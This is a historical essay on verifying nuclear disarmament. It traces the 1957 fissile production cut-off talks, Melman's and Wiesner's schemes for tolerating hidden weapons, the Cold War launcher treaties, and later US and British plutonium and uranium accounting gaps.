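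Eisenhower acknowledged the Soviet warning of May 1955 that a state might evade inspection and make bombs in secret, but answered that the risks of having no control made it imperative to overcome the difficulty. He had been much less hopeful at Geneva about verifying elimination. The difference is reasonable, because secret production requires a plant that inspectors can look for.

According to the ICAAD chronology, Moscow proposed on 27 March 1956 to end tests of thermonuclear weapons whether or not governments agreed on general disarmament. For the next year and a half, much of the debate over nuclear disarmament was about whether a test ban could go ahead without a cut-off in the production of fissile material.

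Late in 1956 the National Security Council adopted a new policy, NSC Action 1553, which became Harold Stassen's directive for the next London session. Henry Cabot Lodge outlined the resulting proposals to the General Assembly's First Committee on 14 January 1957. According to the UN General Assembly's *Regulation, limitation and balanced reduction of all armed forces and all armaments*, he said that no scientific inspection could discover all past production or all existing weapons. He argued that governments should therefore put future production under international supervision and use none of it for weapons, and that if they agreed to this, they could limit and ultimately end nuclear tests.

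Lodge also said that once inspectors controlled future production, it should be easier to estimate earlier production "within a reasonable range of accuracy". He did not explain why, but inspectors stationed at a plant would learn how efficiently it ran and could compare old logs with their own readings. But they could not tell whether someone had removed material years before they arrived. Lodge wanted the estimate as a basis for reducing stockpiles, which required less precision than eliminating them.

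### How the cut-off would have worked

The most detailed American offer came on 31 May 1957, when Stassen gave Valerian Zorin, the head of the Soviet delegation in London, the *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*. It proposed a "comparatively simple" system in which inspectors would work wherever a country produced or used fissile material, and at its stockpiles of material made after the cut-off. Stassen assured Zorin that the inspectors would not manage either country's atomic industry, a prospect that had alarmed the Soviet delegation.

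Stassen proposed that inspectors be in place by 1 March 1959 and that the cut-off take effect a month later, or as soon as possible after that. Neither country would have to stop production before the other was under inspection, but both could produce as fast as they liked until the cut-off. A State Department draft of the clause, in the Office of the Historian's *Department of State Position Paper*, made the date depend on an inspection system "adequate to verify compliance", so a government that wanted more time could have argued that the system was not yet adequate.

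Reactors and enrichment plants could keep running after the cut-off if their output went to civil uses or into supervised storage. Inspectors would presumably have drawn up a material balance at each plant. States would also have to hand over any older material not yet in weapons, though Stassen did not expect the United States to have an appreciable amount left by then. This rule gave states an incentive to put their material into bombs before the deadline. Inspectors also could not have shown that a state had declared all its loose material, because they could not verify how much it had produced before the cut-off.

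The three nuclear states would then begin transferring material from their weapons to peaceful uses in agreed instalments. In an example Stassen gave, the United States would transfer 106 kilograms in 1960 and the Soviet Union 94. As with the 1953 plan, inspectors could weigh what they received without knowing how much remained.

Stassen said much less about secret plants. His system covered listed sites where states produced and used material, which would not have included a secret plant. Aerial and ground inspection might have found one, but only inside the agreed zones. If Moscow refused to open the whole country, the first zone Washington had in mind between North America and the Soviet Union was roughly the Arctic, Alaska, Kamchatka and the Kuril Islands. American officials expected to add zones until the zones covered all Soviet territory. Until then, inspectors could not have searched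 for a plant in the Urals.

### Why new production is easier to check

If a state has made 10 tonnes of plutonium and its plants make another tonne each year, it could hide enough of the original 10 tonnes for 100 weapons within a 5 percent error.

If nobody watches the plants, the same 5 percent error applies to the new plutonium, and the possible hidden stock grows by 10 weapons a year, from 100 to 200 after ten years. If inspectors are at the plants and can measure output to within 1 percent, it grows by only 2 weapons a year and reaches 120. If the plants close, it stays at 100. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a cut-off can slow or stop the growth in uncertainty, although it cannot by itself reduce the uncertainty about existing stocks.

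The smaller error is plausible because inspectors measure the material themselves. If a scale reads low one month, they can recalibrate it and weigh the next month's output correctly. An auditor of old production has only the readings recorded at the time.

Verifying a cut-off also requires less certainty than verifying elimination. In June 1964 the United States gave other governments a working paper on how to inspect a nuclear power under a cut-off. As quoted by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, the paper proposed that inspectors should be able to rule out any violation by such a power that would cause "a significant increase in its existing stockpile". Under this standard, a secret reactor making enough plutonium for 2 bombs a year would matter little in a country that already had 1,000 bombs, though it would matter a great deal in a country with none. Growing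 stockpiles therefore made a cut-off between the two largest nuclear powers easier to verify, even though they had made elimination harder to verify.

### Stassen's memorandum and the British protest

When the Subcommittee met in London in 1957, all five delegations agreed to focus on partial disarmament, as a British delegate later told the UN General Assembly. Stassen returned to Washington in May and reported on the first eight weeks. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), he said the Soviets had dropped their demands to ban all nuclear weapons immediately and to close every American base overseas. He thought they might accept a cut-off if the United States suspended some of its tests when inspection began.

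Dulles told the Council that officials still disagreed considerably about the plan. Eisenhower insisted on the "absolute necessity" of some kind of halt in the arms race, citing the budget warnings that his treasury secretary sent him every day or so. Two days later, on 25 May, he settled the American position at a White House meeting. The delegation then set it out in the *Memorandum From the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, published by the Office of the Historian.

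Within a week Stassen gave Zorin terms that differed from this position in several places.

| Issue | Position approved in May 1957 | Stassen's memorandum, 31 May |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in place | July 1959 or later (estimate) | 1 March 1959 |
| American and Soviet shares of transfers | 55 and 45 percent, or equal if Moscow insisted | Equal, or 53 and 47 percent if Moscow wanted the US to give more |
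| Nuclear tests | A 12-month halt, after which the US intended to resume | A 10-month halt, which the control board could extend |

In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Dulles (1957) told Stassen on 4 June that the paper "exceeded your authority both as to substance and procedure", but he did not list the faults. The earlier date and the possibility of a longer test halt are the clearest departures in substance, though neither was very large.

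The way Stassen presented the paper caused more trouble. He had briefed NATO three days before he gave it to Zorin and had not mentioned it. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, learned of the paper on 1 June and protested to Eisenhower two days later. In his letter, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes from his memoirs, Macmillan also objected to the cut-off itself. He wrote that a cynic might say that "two great nuclear powers would remain", while Britain would have to stop just as it was beginning to build up its nuclear strength and the rest of Europe would have renounced nuclear weapons for good. He added that Stassen had relaxed the conditions for inspection so far that evasion would be easy.

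Stassen had already defended himself on 2 June in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department* (1957), saying that the British, French and Canadians knew the outlines of the new position and that nobody had yet presented a formal paper of American proposals. He later wrote to Dulles that he had read his talking points to Zorin and handed over a copy so that the Soviets would not misinterpret them.

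On 5 June Dulles told Macmillan by telephone that Stassen had instructions to try to get the paper back, or else to make clear that it was not an authorized statement, according to the Office of the Historian. But Dulles was not persuaded by Macmillan's objections, and he also said that Duncan Sandys, the British defence minister, had cleared the points Macmillan disliked. If Dulles was right, the British government had privately accepted the substance of the paper and objected mainly to the Soviets having it.

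Macmillan still wanted to discuss what a cut-off date would mean for Britain. Dulles put him off in June, writing in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that neither he nor the president expected a firm agreement with the Russians soon. Britain then agreed to join the proposals. On 26 June, Eisenhower thanked Macmillan and reaffirmed an earlier understanding about the British nuclear position in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1957). Eisenhower called it "quite problematic" whether Moscow would accept either the idea or the inspection. Britain probably found it easier to agree because Soviet acceptance seemed unlikely.

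### The package of 29 August and the last meeting

By late August the talks were going badly. On 27 August Zorin, who was chairing the meeting, read out a long statement from his government. According to the UN Disarmament Commission's *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1957), the Soviet government accused the Western powers of using the talks as cover while NATO prepared to give atomic weapons to more of its members, including West Germany. It again asked for a separate halt to nuclear tests, for two or three years if the West would not agree to a permanent one, and was willing to have control posts in the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and the Pacific.

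Two days later the four Western delegations presented a joint package. It included a cut-off, a suspension of tests, and troop cuts that would bring the United States and the Soviet Union each down to 2.5 million, then 2.1 million, then 1.7 million. It would also have allowed states to use nuclear weapons only in self-defence. The last section made all these provisions "inseparable", as Lay told the National Security Council that autumn. Farley described the cut-off in *Tabs A–E to Memorandum From Farley to John Foster Dulles* as a key element that depended on acceptance of everything else.

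The Western governments linked the test ban to the production cut-off because a test ban alone would not have limited the stockpiles. A country can stop testing and still build thousands of bombs to designs it has already tested. But they also made the whole package inseparable, so the cut-off depended on troop levels and inspection zones that had little to do with plutonium. Lay noted that friendly governments criticized the clause too. The American ambassador in Moscow thought that the Soviets genuinely wanted a first agreement but that this package heavily favoured the West.

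Zorin attacked the package as soon as he heard it. Stassen flew home to consult Eisenhower and said he still thought the Soviets were negotiating seriously, according to *“Show-Down” Likely At Arms Talks*, a press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

At the last meeting, on 6 September, the delegates argued mostly about when to meet again. The Western side proposed 1 October, or whenever the General Assembly finished its opening debate. Zorin refused to fix a date until the Assembly had discussed disarmament, and thought it naive to expect two more weeks of talks to settle what five and a half months had not. The delegates could not agree on a sentence expressing the hope of meeting again. According to the UN Disarmament Commission record, they eventually agreed to leave the paragraph out of their report.

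In the Assembly that autumn, Britain and 23 other governments sponsored a resolution asking that priority go to an agreement along the lines of the package (Hansard 1957). The Assembly adopted it in November. By then the Soviet Union had announced that it would no longer take part in the Disarmament Commission or its Subcommittee with their existing membership, which ended the five-power talks.

### Soviet objections and Western replies

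On 10 October, Andrei Gromyko, by now the Soviet foreign minister, explained his government's objections to the cut-off. According to the UN General Assembly record, he said that a state could still make bombs from material it already had, so the number of bombs would rise. He added that the proposal did not prohibit nuclear weapons and so had the effect of "legalizing their use".

Gromyko's first point was partly right. Under Stassen's terms, states would have had to turn over older material that was not in weapons, which should have prevented them from making bombs out of it. But the United States insisted on the right to rebuild its old bombs into new types, including smaller ones for air defence. A state could make several small bombs from the material in one large one, so the number of bombs could rise even if nobody cheated.

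Jules Moch of France had replied to the second objection on 6 September. He said that without a ban on using nuclear weapons, the UN Charter would still forbid their use in aggression, whereas a complete ban would deny the victim of an attack a means of defence. Moch also complained that Moscow would accept a cut-off only if states destroyed their existing stocks at the same time, although it knew that nobody could verify the destruction. This condition would have delayed a cut-off that inspectors could verify.

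The United States had much more material, which gave Moscow another reason to be wary. A cut-off would have preserved that lead, and equal transfers would have increased it in relative terms. For example, if two countries with 30 and 10 tonnes each gave up 5 tonnes, the ratio between their stocks would rise from 3:1 to 5:1. Stassen's alternative split of 53 to 47 would hardly have changed this. To keep the ratio at 3:1, the country with more material would have to give up three times as much as the other.

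The ratio mattered less if both sides already had enough bombs to devastate each other, as the Oppenheimer Panel had expected. But in 1957 the Soviet Union was still catching up, and its leaders could not be sure that they had enough. The transfers would not have reduced the stockpiles much, because under the approved American position they were limited and each nuclear power would keep a "very substantial" capability.

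### A brake on new nuclear states

American officials also wanted the cut-off because it might prevent other countries from building bombs. In May 1957 Stassen listed this first among his aims for the London talks. He told the National Security Council that if the three nuclear powers reached no agreement, France would start making nuclear weapons in two months and would need about 18 months to finish one. He said West Germany would then probably follow. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960, about a year later than he had estimated.

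Under the American plan, every signatory except the three nuclear powers would give up the right to make or own nuclear weapons. The three powers had to offer something in return, and the cut-off was part of it. Stassen gave Eisenhower the same reason for limiting the use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower thought limits on use were a political question and did not belong in a disarmament plan.

Macmillan had pointed out that the bargain was lopsided, since the three nuclear powers would keep their weapons and the others would have none. He became more favourable once Britain had more weapons of its own. In *Message From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, he later wrote that he might contemplate a production cut-off, but that total nuclear disarmament would be dangerous because of the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Civil nuclear power gave Washington another reason to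 keep pursuing a cut-off. In *Letter From Eisenhower to Khrushchev*, written before the Geneva disarmament talks of March 1960, Eisenhower warned that new power reactors in many countries might supply material to new nuclear powers. He offered a cut-off with simultaneous transfers from weapon stocks.

### The treaty since the 1960s

The State Department came to favour a cut-off separate from the rest of the 1957 package, and American negotiators continued to propose one. By the mid-1960s they were offering to transfer 60 tonnes of uranium-235 from weapon stocks if the Soviet Union transferred 40. This was more generous than Stassen's split, but the American stockpile was still several times larger, so the transfers would again have increased the relative American lead.

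*We can't go on the way we are*, a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, treats the proposed cut-off in fissile production as partly a propaganda tool in these years. It finds that American support for the idea depended on how officials judged the balance of fissile stocks. A cut-off appeals most to the side that is ahead. The collection also finds that powerful people in Washington opposed the proposal.

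The end of the Cold War removed much of that rivalry, and in December 1993 the General Assembly called for a verifiable treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. In 1995 members of the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva negotiating body that works by consensus, agreed on a mandate for the talks. They had disagreed about whether the treaty should cover past production, according to CISTEC, a Japanese export-control research centre, so they allowed any government to raise the issue during negotiations.

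The compromise achieved little. In May 2006 the United States proposed a draft treaty that excluded existing stocks, according to UN Geneva's *United States tables draft fissile material cut treaty* (2006). The Acronym Institute pointed out that the draft also had no provision for verification. This was odd, since the original case for a cut-off was that inspectors could check new production even though they could not check old stocks.

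From 2009 Pakistan refused to let negotiations begin on a treaty that ignored existing stocks, because India had more material. The Soviet Union was in much the same position in 1957. A country with less material sees a production cut-off as a way to keep it behind, and it can block the talks if starting them requires consensus.

Several proposals fall between ignoring old stocks and eliminating them. IPFM (2009) discusses having states promise not to make weapons from material they already hold for other purposes. A draft treaty described by NTI, an American nuclear security organization, would have states declare any material that exceeds their military needs and place it under IAEA monitoring. Inspectors could check that this material stayed where it was, but each government would still decide how much its military needed.

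At the end of 2026 there is still no cut-off treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain and France say they have stopped making fissile material for weapons, but without the inspection that Stassen proposed. In wider nuclear diplomacy, disputes blocked progress at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found governments still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

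## Disarmament schemes that tolerate hidden weapons, 1958 to 1991

A production cut-off would have kept the uncertainty about fissile stocks from growing, but it offered little to people who still wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. After the Subcommittee broke up, American academics looked for ways to disarm even if some old weapons stayed hidden. Some proposed questioning people as well as searching buildings. Others assumed that inspectors would miss some weapons and asked how many would matter.

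### Asking people where the weapons are

Seymour Melman, a professor at Columbia University, began a study of inspection in January 1957. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) argued that inspection could work without being perfect if it made cheating extremely difficult. He estimated that a cheat would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate a large country, assuming that about half reached their targets. Each intercontinental missile cost about 2 million dollars to produce, or 400,000 hours of work at 5 dollars an hour. The whole force would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work, which would be very hard to hide.

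This reasoning does not cover weapons a state built before the inspectors came. Melman considered checking them against military records, since armies usually give costly equipment serial numbers and record each transfer. Inspectors could also test the age of the paper and ink. But a government might have falsified its records on a large scale, so he did not think they were a firm basis for verification.

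Two of his contributors, Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein, tried to estimate a factory's past output instead. Their method was to measure how output varies with inputs such as electricity or water, then apply the result to old meter readings. They tested it at an American plant that made a precision motor-driven product, and found that the error could well be too large for checking a weapon stockpile. The plant's workers had become steadily more productive, so current measurements were a poor guide to earlier years. Inspectors using the method would also have had difficulty detecting a manager who had always removed the same share of the output.

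Melman concluded that checking a declared stock by accounting for materials remained "substantially unsolved". He asked three teams of technically trained people to devise ways of evading inspection. One team judged that the best method was to hide arms while the inspection system was being set up, and Melman agreed.

Melman's remedy was "inspection by the people". A treaty would oblige citizens to report violations, and the inspectors would have radio and television time to explain what to look for. People could report by ordinary post, and the inspectors would regularly mail themselves test letters to check for interception. Informants would get protection and, if necessary, help to move abroad. Melman did not propose paying them, though others at the time suggested rewards. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) recommended a similar search for violations "in people, not in places" as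 a supplement to physical inspection.

A single defector could expose a secret programme. In a poll commissioned in March 1958 for Melman's study, 83 percent of respondents in Japan, 80 percent in the United States and 50 percent in Britain said they would report secret weapon-making in their own country. There was no comparable poll in the Soviet Union, where Melman conceded that inspectors might get little help from the public. This was a serious gap, because Western governments worried most about Soviet stocks. Hiding finished plutonium would also take far fewer people than building hundreds of missiles, although former plant workers might remember how much they had made.

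### Fifty hidden bombs against 200 missiles

In an essay in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised Eisenhower and later became President Kennedy's science adviser, reported an estimate that physical methods alone would leave between 50 and 500 large nuclear weapons in doubt. He thought that intensive research could greatly reduce this range. Until then, he wanted each side to keep a small force of nuclear missiles that could survive an attack and strike back.

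If inspectors missed 50 bombs and both countries had otherwise disarmed, the government that hid them could threaten its rival's main cities, and the rival could not retaliate. But if each country openly kept 200 missiles in concrete silos, that government would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's missiles to escape retaliation. Wiesner also used 200 missiles in his own example, and elsewhere in the essay he noted that separate American army and navy studies had found 200 relatively secure missiles to be an adequate deterrent.

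If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying a silo, and the attacker aims m missiles at each of N silos, the average number left is

survivors = N × (1/2)^m.

Five missiles per silo, or 1,000 in all, would leave about 6 of the 200 silos intact. This roughly matches Wiesner's estimate that an attacker would need 1,000 missiles for a 90 percent chance of reducing the force to 10. His estimate may have favoured the attacker, because he also wrote that a five-megaton bomb produces the pressure needed to destroy a silo only within about 0.7 miles. With the median error of one mile in his example, a missile carrying that bomb would destroy its target less than a third of the time, and 1,000 of them would leave about 37 silos intact.

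The table applies the even-chance assumption to several cases. In each, the cheat has a missile for every hidden bomb and can also fire its legal missiles.

| Missiles each side openly keeps | Missiles the attacker has hidden | Victim's missiles left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 50 | 88 |
| 200 | 500 | 19 |
| 20 | 50 | 2 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 |

Hiding 50 extra missiles gains an attacker very little when each side legally has 200, but might be enough to tempt an attacker when each side has only 20, because 88 large weapons can destroy a country about as thoroughly as 100. The smallest safe force therefore depends on how many weapons inspectors could have missed. Governments could start with large forces and modest inspection, then cut the forces as inspection improved.

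Inspectors would also have an easier job under this scheme, because they would not have to find every hidden missile. If they had a 5 percent chance of finding any particular missile, they would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one out of 50. A government that needed hundreds of hidden missiles to gain an advantage would almost certainly be caught.

Wiesner suggested that each side begin with 100 to 400 large nuclear weapons. Surplus weapons would go into supervised depots, and their owners could take them back if the agreement failed. The retaliatory forces would shrink as governments gained confidence in the inspectors, and disappear only after an international security force could keep the peace. He warned that effective missile defences would upset the balance and wanted to ban them if they looked feasible.

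His argument depends heavily on missile accuracy, as he acknowledged. If each missile had a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker's 200 legal missiles could reduce the other side's 200 to about 20 without any hidden weapons. Missiles on submarines avoid this problem as long as the attacker cannot find the submarines.

The number of missiles that must survive also depends on what losses would deter the opponent. Some American experts believed that Soviet leaders would sacrifice a third of their population to dominate the world, in which case 100 or 200 missiles might have to survive. Wiesner thought the prospect of losing their major cities would deter them, so a few surviving missiles would be enough.

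Melman disliked any policy that accepted keeping the weapons. In a speech reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Melman Attacks Defeatists Who Favor Arms Control* (1960), he called arms control a military plan and its supporters the "defeatists of American society". Wiesner also wanted eventual abolition, but his method becomes less reliable as it approaches that goal, because each reduction makes any hidden weapons matter more.

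### Gromyko's offer and the Geneva talks of 1962

By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had both submitted plans for general and complete disarmament, under which states would keep only the forces they needed for internal order. The two powers negotiated in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which included neutral countries as well as members of the two alliances.

On 31 August Britain submitted a 25-page paper with charts, *The technical possibility of international control of fissile material production* (1962). Wiesner's argument had changed what such work could achieve. For example, if a country had made 50 tonnes of plutonium and each bomb needed 5 kilograms, a 10 percent error would leave 1,000 bombs in doubt and a 1 percent error would leave 100. Neither estimate would be accurate enough for countries to abolish nuclear weapons with confidence, but the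 better one would allow both sides to keep much smaller forces.

Three weeks later, on 21 September, Andrei Gromyko offered the General Assembly something close to Wiesner's idea. The Soviet draft treaty had required states to destroy all their means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first of three stages. Gromyko now suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep a small, agreed number of missiles until the second stage. A year later he extended this to the end of the third stage. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, said the first offer gave "a considerable chance of progress", according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1279th Meeting* (1962).

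The offer was a notable change, because Soviet leaders rejected the theory behind it. In the same speech, printed in *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, Gromyko called the "balance of fear" half a step from the even more dangerous doctrine of preventive nuclear war. Gromyko wanted to cut to a few missiles almost at once, whereas Wiesner would have made deep cuts only after inspectors had proved themselves. Soviet negotiators were willing to let inspectors watch weapons being destroyed, but resisted searches for weapons that a state might have kept. A small retained force is least safe under these conditions, as the case of 20 legal and 50 hidden missiles shows.

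Joseph Godber, a British minister, supported a compromise based on an idea from the American lawyer Louis Sohn. Each country would be divided into zones. Once a country had eliminated 10 percent of its arms, the other side would choose 10 percent of its zones to inspect, and the two percentages would rise together. In the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Godber argues that this met the Soviet demand that inspection never run ahead of disarmament. Because a government could not know which zones the other side would choose, it would risk discovery wherever it hid weapons.

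### Why general and complete disarmament failed

On 21 November 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on general and complete disarmament by 84 votes to none, with one abstention. Despite this broad support, the two main powers disagreed about what the world should look like while disarmament was under way.

Dean objected that the first stage of the Soviet plan would abolish nuclear delivery systems and foreign bases and cut conventional arms by 30 percent. He argued that the United States, with oceans on both sides, could then do little for distant allies, while Soviet forces could still move overland from East Germany to China. The Soviet negotiator, Valerian Zorin, replied that his country could not give up its long-range missiles while American bases surrounded it. The United States wanted proportional cuts in all kinds of weapons, but Zorin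 thought it made little sense to treat nuclear weapons like pistols.

Zorin also said that governments should agree on what to destroy before settling how to check it. He argued that inspecting armed forces without reducing them would not prevent war. Dean wanted an international organization to verify reductions in every stage. The two sides also disagreed about who would keep the peace after disarmament. The United States wanted a UN force but had not decided whether the great powers could veto its use. Zorin objected that the American plan would let international forces have nuclear weapons.

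Keeping a few missiles addressed only the fear of a hidden nuclear force and did nothing about troops, bases or the veto. Part of the American government had also been reluctant to negotiate on nuclear weapons at all. In *Letter From Gates to Herter*, Gates outlined for the secretary of state a policy review from around 1960. The review listed both the elimination of nuclear weapons and limits on their number among the measures that "should not be presently negotiated". In 1964 a British delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that it had failed to agree on any disarmament measure that session.

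### Counting what satellites could see

Zorin argued in 1962 that destroying delivery vehicles instead of warheads would make control easier. The superpowers later counted delivery vehicles too, but to limit them rather than abolish them. A missile silo takes many months to dig, needs roads and heavy equipment, and stays in one place. Missile submarines come out of a few large shipyards. Reconnaissance satellites could photograph both, so the United States could count Soviet launchers without the inspectors Moscow had refused to admit.

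The limits also had to be high enough that nobody could secretly build a decisive advantage. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* describes this as the intellectual basis of the strategic arms talks that President Johnson proposed and President Nixon carried out. The same essay suggests a later move to single-warhead missiles, perhaps as few as 500 on each side, with the total set at the lowest number that could be monitored. This applied Wiesner's reasoning to missiles a state might build in future, not to bombs it had already made.

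The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) came in 1972. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and submarines. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its forces from them. A companion treaty restricted missile defences, as Wiesner had recommended. But the freeze did not limit warheads, and both countries were learning to put several on one missile. The number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s while the number of launchers hardly changed. One missile with several accurate warheads could also threaten several silos, which undermined the favourable calculations of 1960.

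SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, dealt with part of this problem through counting rules. If a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. A satellite could identify a missile's type even though it could not see inside the nose cone.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases and watched the two countries destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991. A complete ban on a type of missile was simpler to check than a limit, because even one missile would be a violation. But the two countries could remove the nuclear devices before destroying the missiles and reuse the material.

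START I, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 strategic delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, counted by the number the treaty attributed to each missile and bomber. Inspectors could check that a missile carried no more warheads than its attributed number, but a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it carried a dozen or more bombs. The treaty did not require either country to destroy warheads, declare those in storage or disclose its stock of fissile material.

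### The problem they went round

These treaties show, as General Loper had suggested in January 1955, that some kinds of disarmament could be verified despite uncertainty about old plutonium. Two countries with thousands of deployed warheads could tolerate a few hundred hidden ones, especially if a cheating country also needed hidden missiles to deliver them. Counting launchers was a workable way to limit the danger of a surprise attack.

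Limiting launchers avoided the 1955 problem of unaccountable fissile stockpiles but did not solve it for abolition. Inspectors could confirm that a silo was empty without learning where its warhead had gone, and a state that had given up its missiles could still put a hidden bomb in an aircraft or a ship. The launcher treaties also left fissile production unrestricted, so the totals that inspectors would eventually have to reconstruct kept growing. Outside estimates of Russia's highly enriched uranium now have an uncertainty of 120 tonnes, which equals 4,800 of the IAEA's significant quantities and is nearly ten times the top of Wiesner's range. Access to Russian plants and records might reduce this uncertainty considerably, but no treaty between 1972 and 1991 provided that access. Two years after START I, Fetter (1993) still had to argue in *Nuclear archaeology* that accounting for past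 production should be an important part of nuclear disarmament.

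## Reconstructing past production from records and old reactors, 1992 to 2026

Governments soon began to publish the kind of account Fetter had called for. In December 1993 the U.S. Department of Energy declassified the size of the plutonium stocks at eight of its sites, and in February 1996 it released a plutonium balance covering half a century. Outsiders could now compare the 1955 claim with real figures.

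### The American plutonium account

The department started with the 111.4 tonnes of plutonium that the United States had produced or acquired by September 1994, and subtracted everything it could explain. Nuclear tests and the bombing of Nagasaki had used 3.4 tonnes. Another 3.4 tonnes had gone into waste, reactors had consumed 1.2 tonnes, and smaller amounts had decayed or gone to industry and other countries. That should have left about 102 tonnes, but the measured stock was 99.5 tonnes. The inventory difference was 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5 percent of the total, enough for 560 bombs at 5 kilograms each.

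In *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 account, the department traced 68 percent of this gap to the years before the late 1960s, when measurements were less accurate. Contractors later recovered 0.3 tonnes of the missing plutonium while dismantling the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, where workers had machined plutonium weapon parts, and clean-up at Hanford recovered another 0.1 tonnes. In *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012), the department put the remaining gap at 2.4 tonnes.

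The US Department of Energy thought that badly measured waste explained much of the remaining inventory difference. Between 1954 and 1970, Rocky Flats recorded 333 kilograms of plutonium in the waste it sent to Idaho for burial. Investigators later recalculated the figure as 1,101 kilograms. The amount for 1960 alone rose from 4.4 kilograms to 70. If the department reclassifies the extra 769 kilograms as waste, the inventory difference will fall to about 1.6 tonnes, enough for about 330 bombs.

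An American official can reasonably find this reassuring, but a foreign inspector would be told that three-quarters of a tonne of missing plutonium went into drums the government buried decades ago, and he would have to dig them up to check. The department itself gives its waste figures a wide margin of uncertainty.

### Uranium, and a British surplus

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* reports that the United States acquired highly enriched uranium containing 864.4 tonnes of uranium-235 between 1945 and September 1996. The remaining stock calculated from the records was 620.3 tonnes, which matched what the department had only because the accountants had already subtracted an inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes, as if it were a known loss. That difference is less than 0.4 percent of the amount acquired, but it equals 128 of the IAEA's significant quantities.

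The 3.2 tonnes also excludes the long chains of barriers in the diffusion plants, which did most of the enriching. The department reported the gap there separately because it had no practical way to tell how much of it was highly enriched. When it tried to balance total uranium instead of uranium-235, it found 9.6 tonnes more than it expected from its records, probably because nobody could find the figures for uranium blended at Oak Ridge before 1976.

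The department had already made a larger error in the production total. In June 1994 it announced that the United States had produced 994 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, a figure it later corrected to 1,045.4 tonnes. If the additional uranium had the same average enrichment as the rest, it contained about 42 tonnes of uranium-235, or nearly 1,700 significant quantities. This was more than ten times the inventory difference, even though the department was trying to be open.

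Britain found more plutonium at Aldermaston, the site that makes its warhead components, than its records showed. In *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, the British government put recorded deliveries to the site at 16.83 tonnes and recorded removals at 13.61 tonnes, which should have left 3.22 tonnes. Auditors found 3.51 tonnes, and the surplus of 0.29 tonnes is enough for 58 bombs.

A surplus means that deliveries went unrecorded or that someone overstated what left the site, and either mistake could have concealed a real loss. Staff had destroyed the early transfer documents from Sellafield, the main supplier, and 0.37 tonnes had come from sites that the surviving papers did not identify. The review checked deliveries to the weapon factory but not production, since it did not follow plutonium from the reactors through reprocessing.

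| Account | Total acquired (tonnes) | Inventory difference (tonnes) | Share of total | Equivalent in weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plutonium to 1994 | 111.4 | 2.8 missing | 2.5% | 560 |
| US plutonium to 2009 | 111.7 | 2.4 missing | 2.1% | 480 |
| US uranium-235 to 1996 | 864.4 | 3.2 missing | 0.4% | 128 |
| British plutonium to 1999 | 16.8 | 0.29 surplus | 1.7% | 58 |

The last column assumes 5 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon.

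Modern accounting leaves much smaller discrepancies. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25* lists an apparent gain of 1.1 kilograms of plutonium at Sellafield for the year, well under one significant quantity. This improvement supports the argument for a production cut-off.

### Why a gap is not evidence of theft

Many accounting errors are in the same direction, so they add up over the years instead of cancelling. If a plant doesn't measure traces of plutonium in its waste water, its real stock falls a little further below its recorded stock every day. Material stuck in ducts and glove boxes also goes unweighed until the building is demolished. Contractors at Rocky Flats found plutonium in ducts and glove boxes when they took buildings down.

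The pattern across sites also suggests ordinary error. The plants that handled the most plutonium had the largest differences. Savannah River had 422 kilograms more uranium-235 than its records accounted for, which theft would not explain. The department's staff also check whether a gap coincides with a break-in or suspicious behaviour by an employee.

None of this excludes theft. The largest difference at any commercial site in the American account, 345 kilograms of uranium-235, was at the fuel plant near Pittsburgh from which Israel may have obtained uranium. Another fuel company had a difference of 325 kilograms. Investigators need other evidence, such as witnesses or samples, to tell theft from bad bookkeeping.

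A state could have hidden more fissile material than its inventory difference. If a government secretly set aside a tonne of plutonium and recorded it as waste, its books would still balance. The American and British figures show how closely an honest government can reconcile its own records when it has full access to them. A foreign inspector needs evidence that is independent of the government's records.

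### How graphite preserves a reactor's history

Most reactors built to make plutonium contain a large stack of graphite, a form of carbon that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Operators replace the fuel many times, but most of the graphite stays for the reactor's whole life. Fetter proposed using the graphite as a record of how many neutrons had passed through it.

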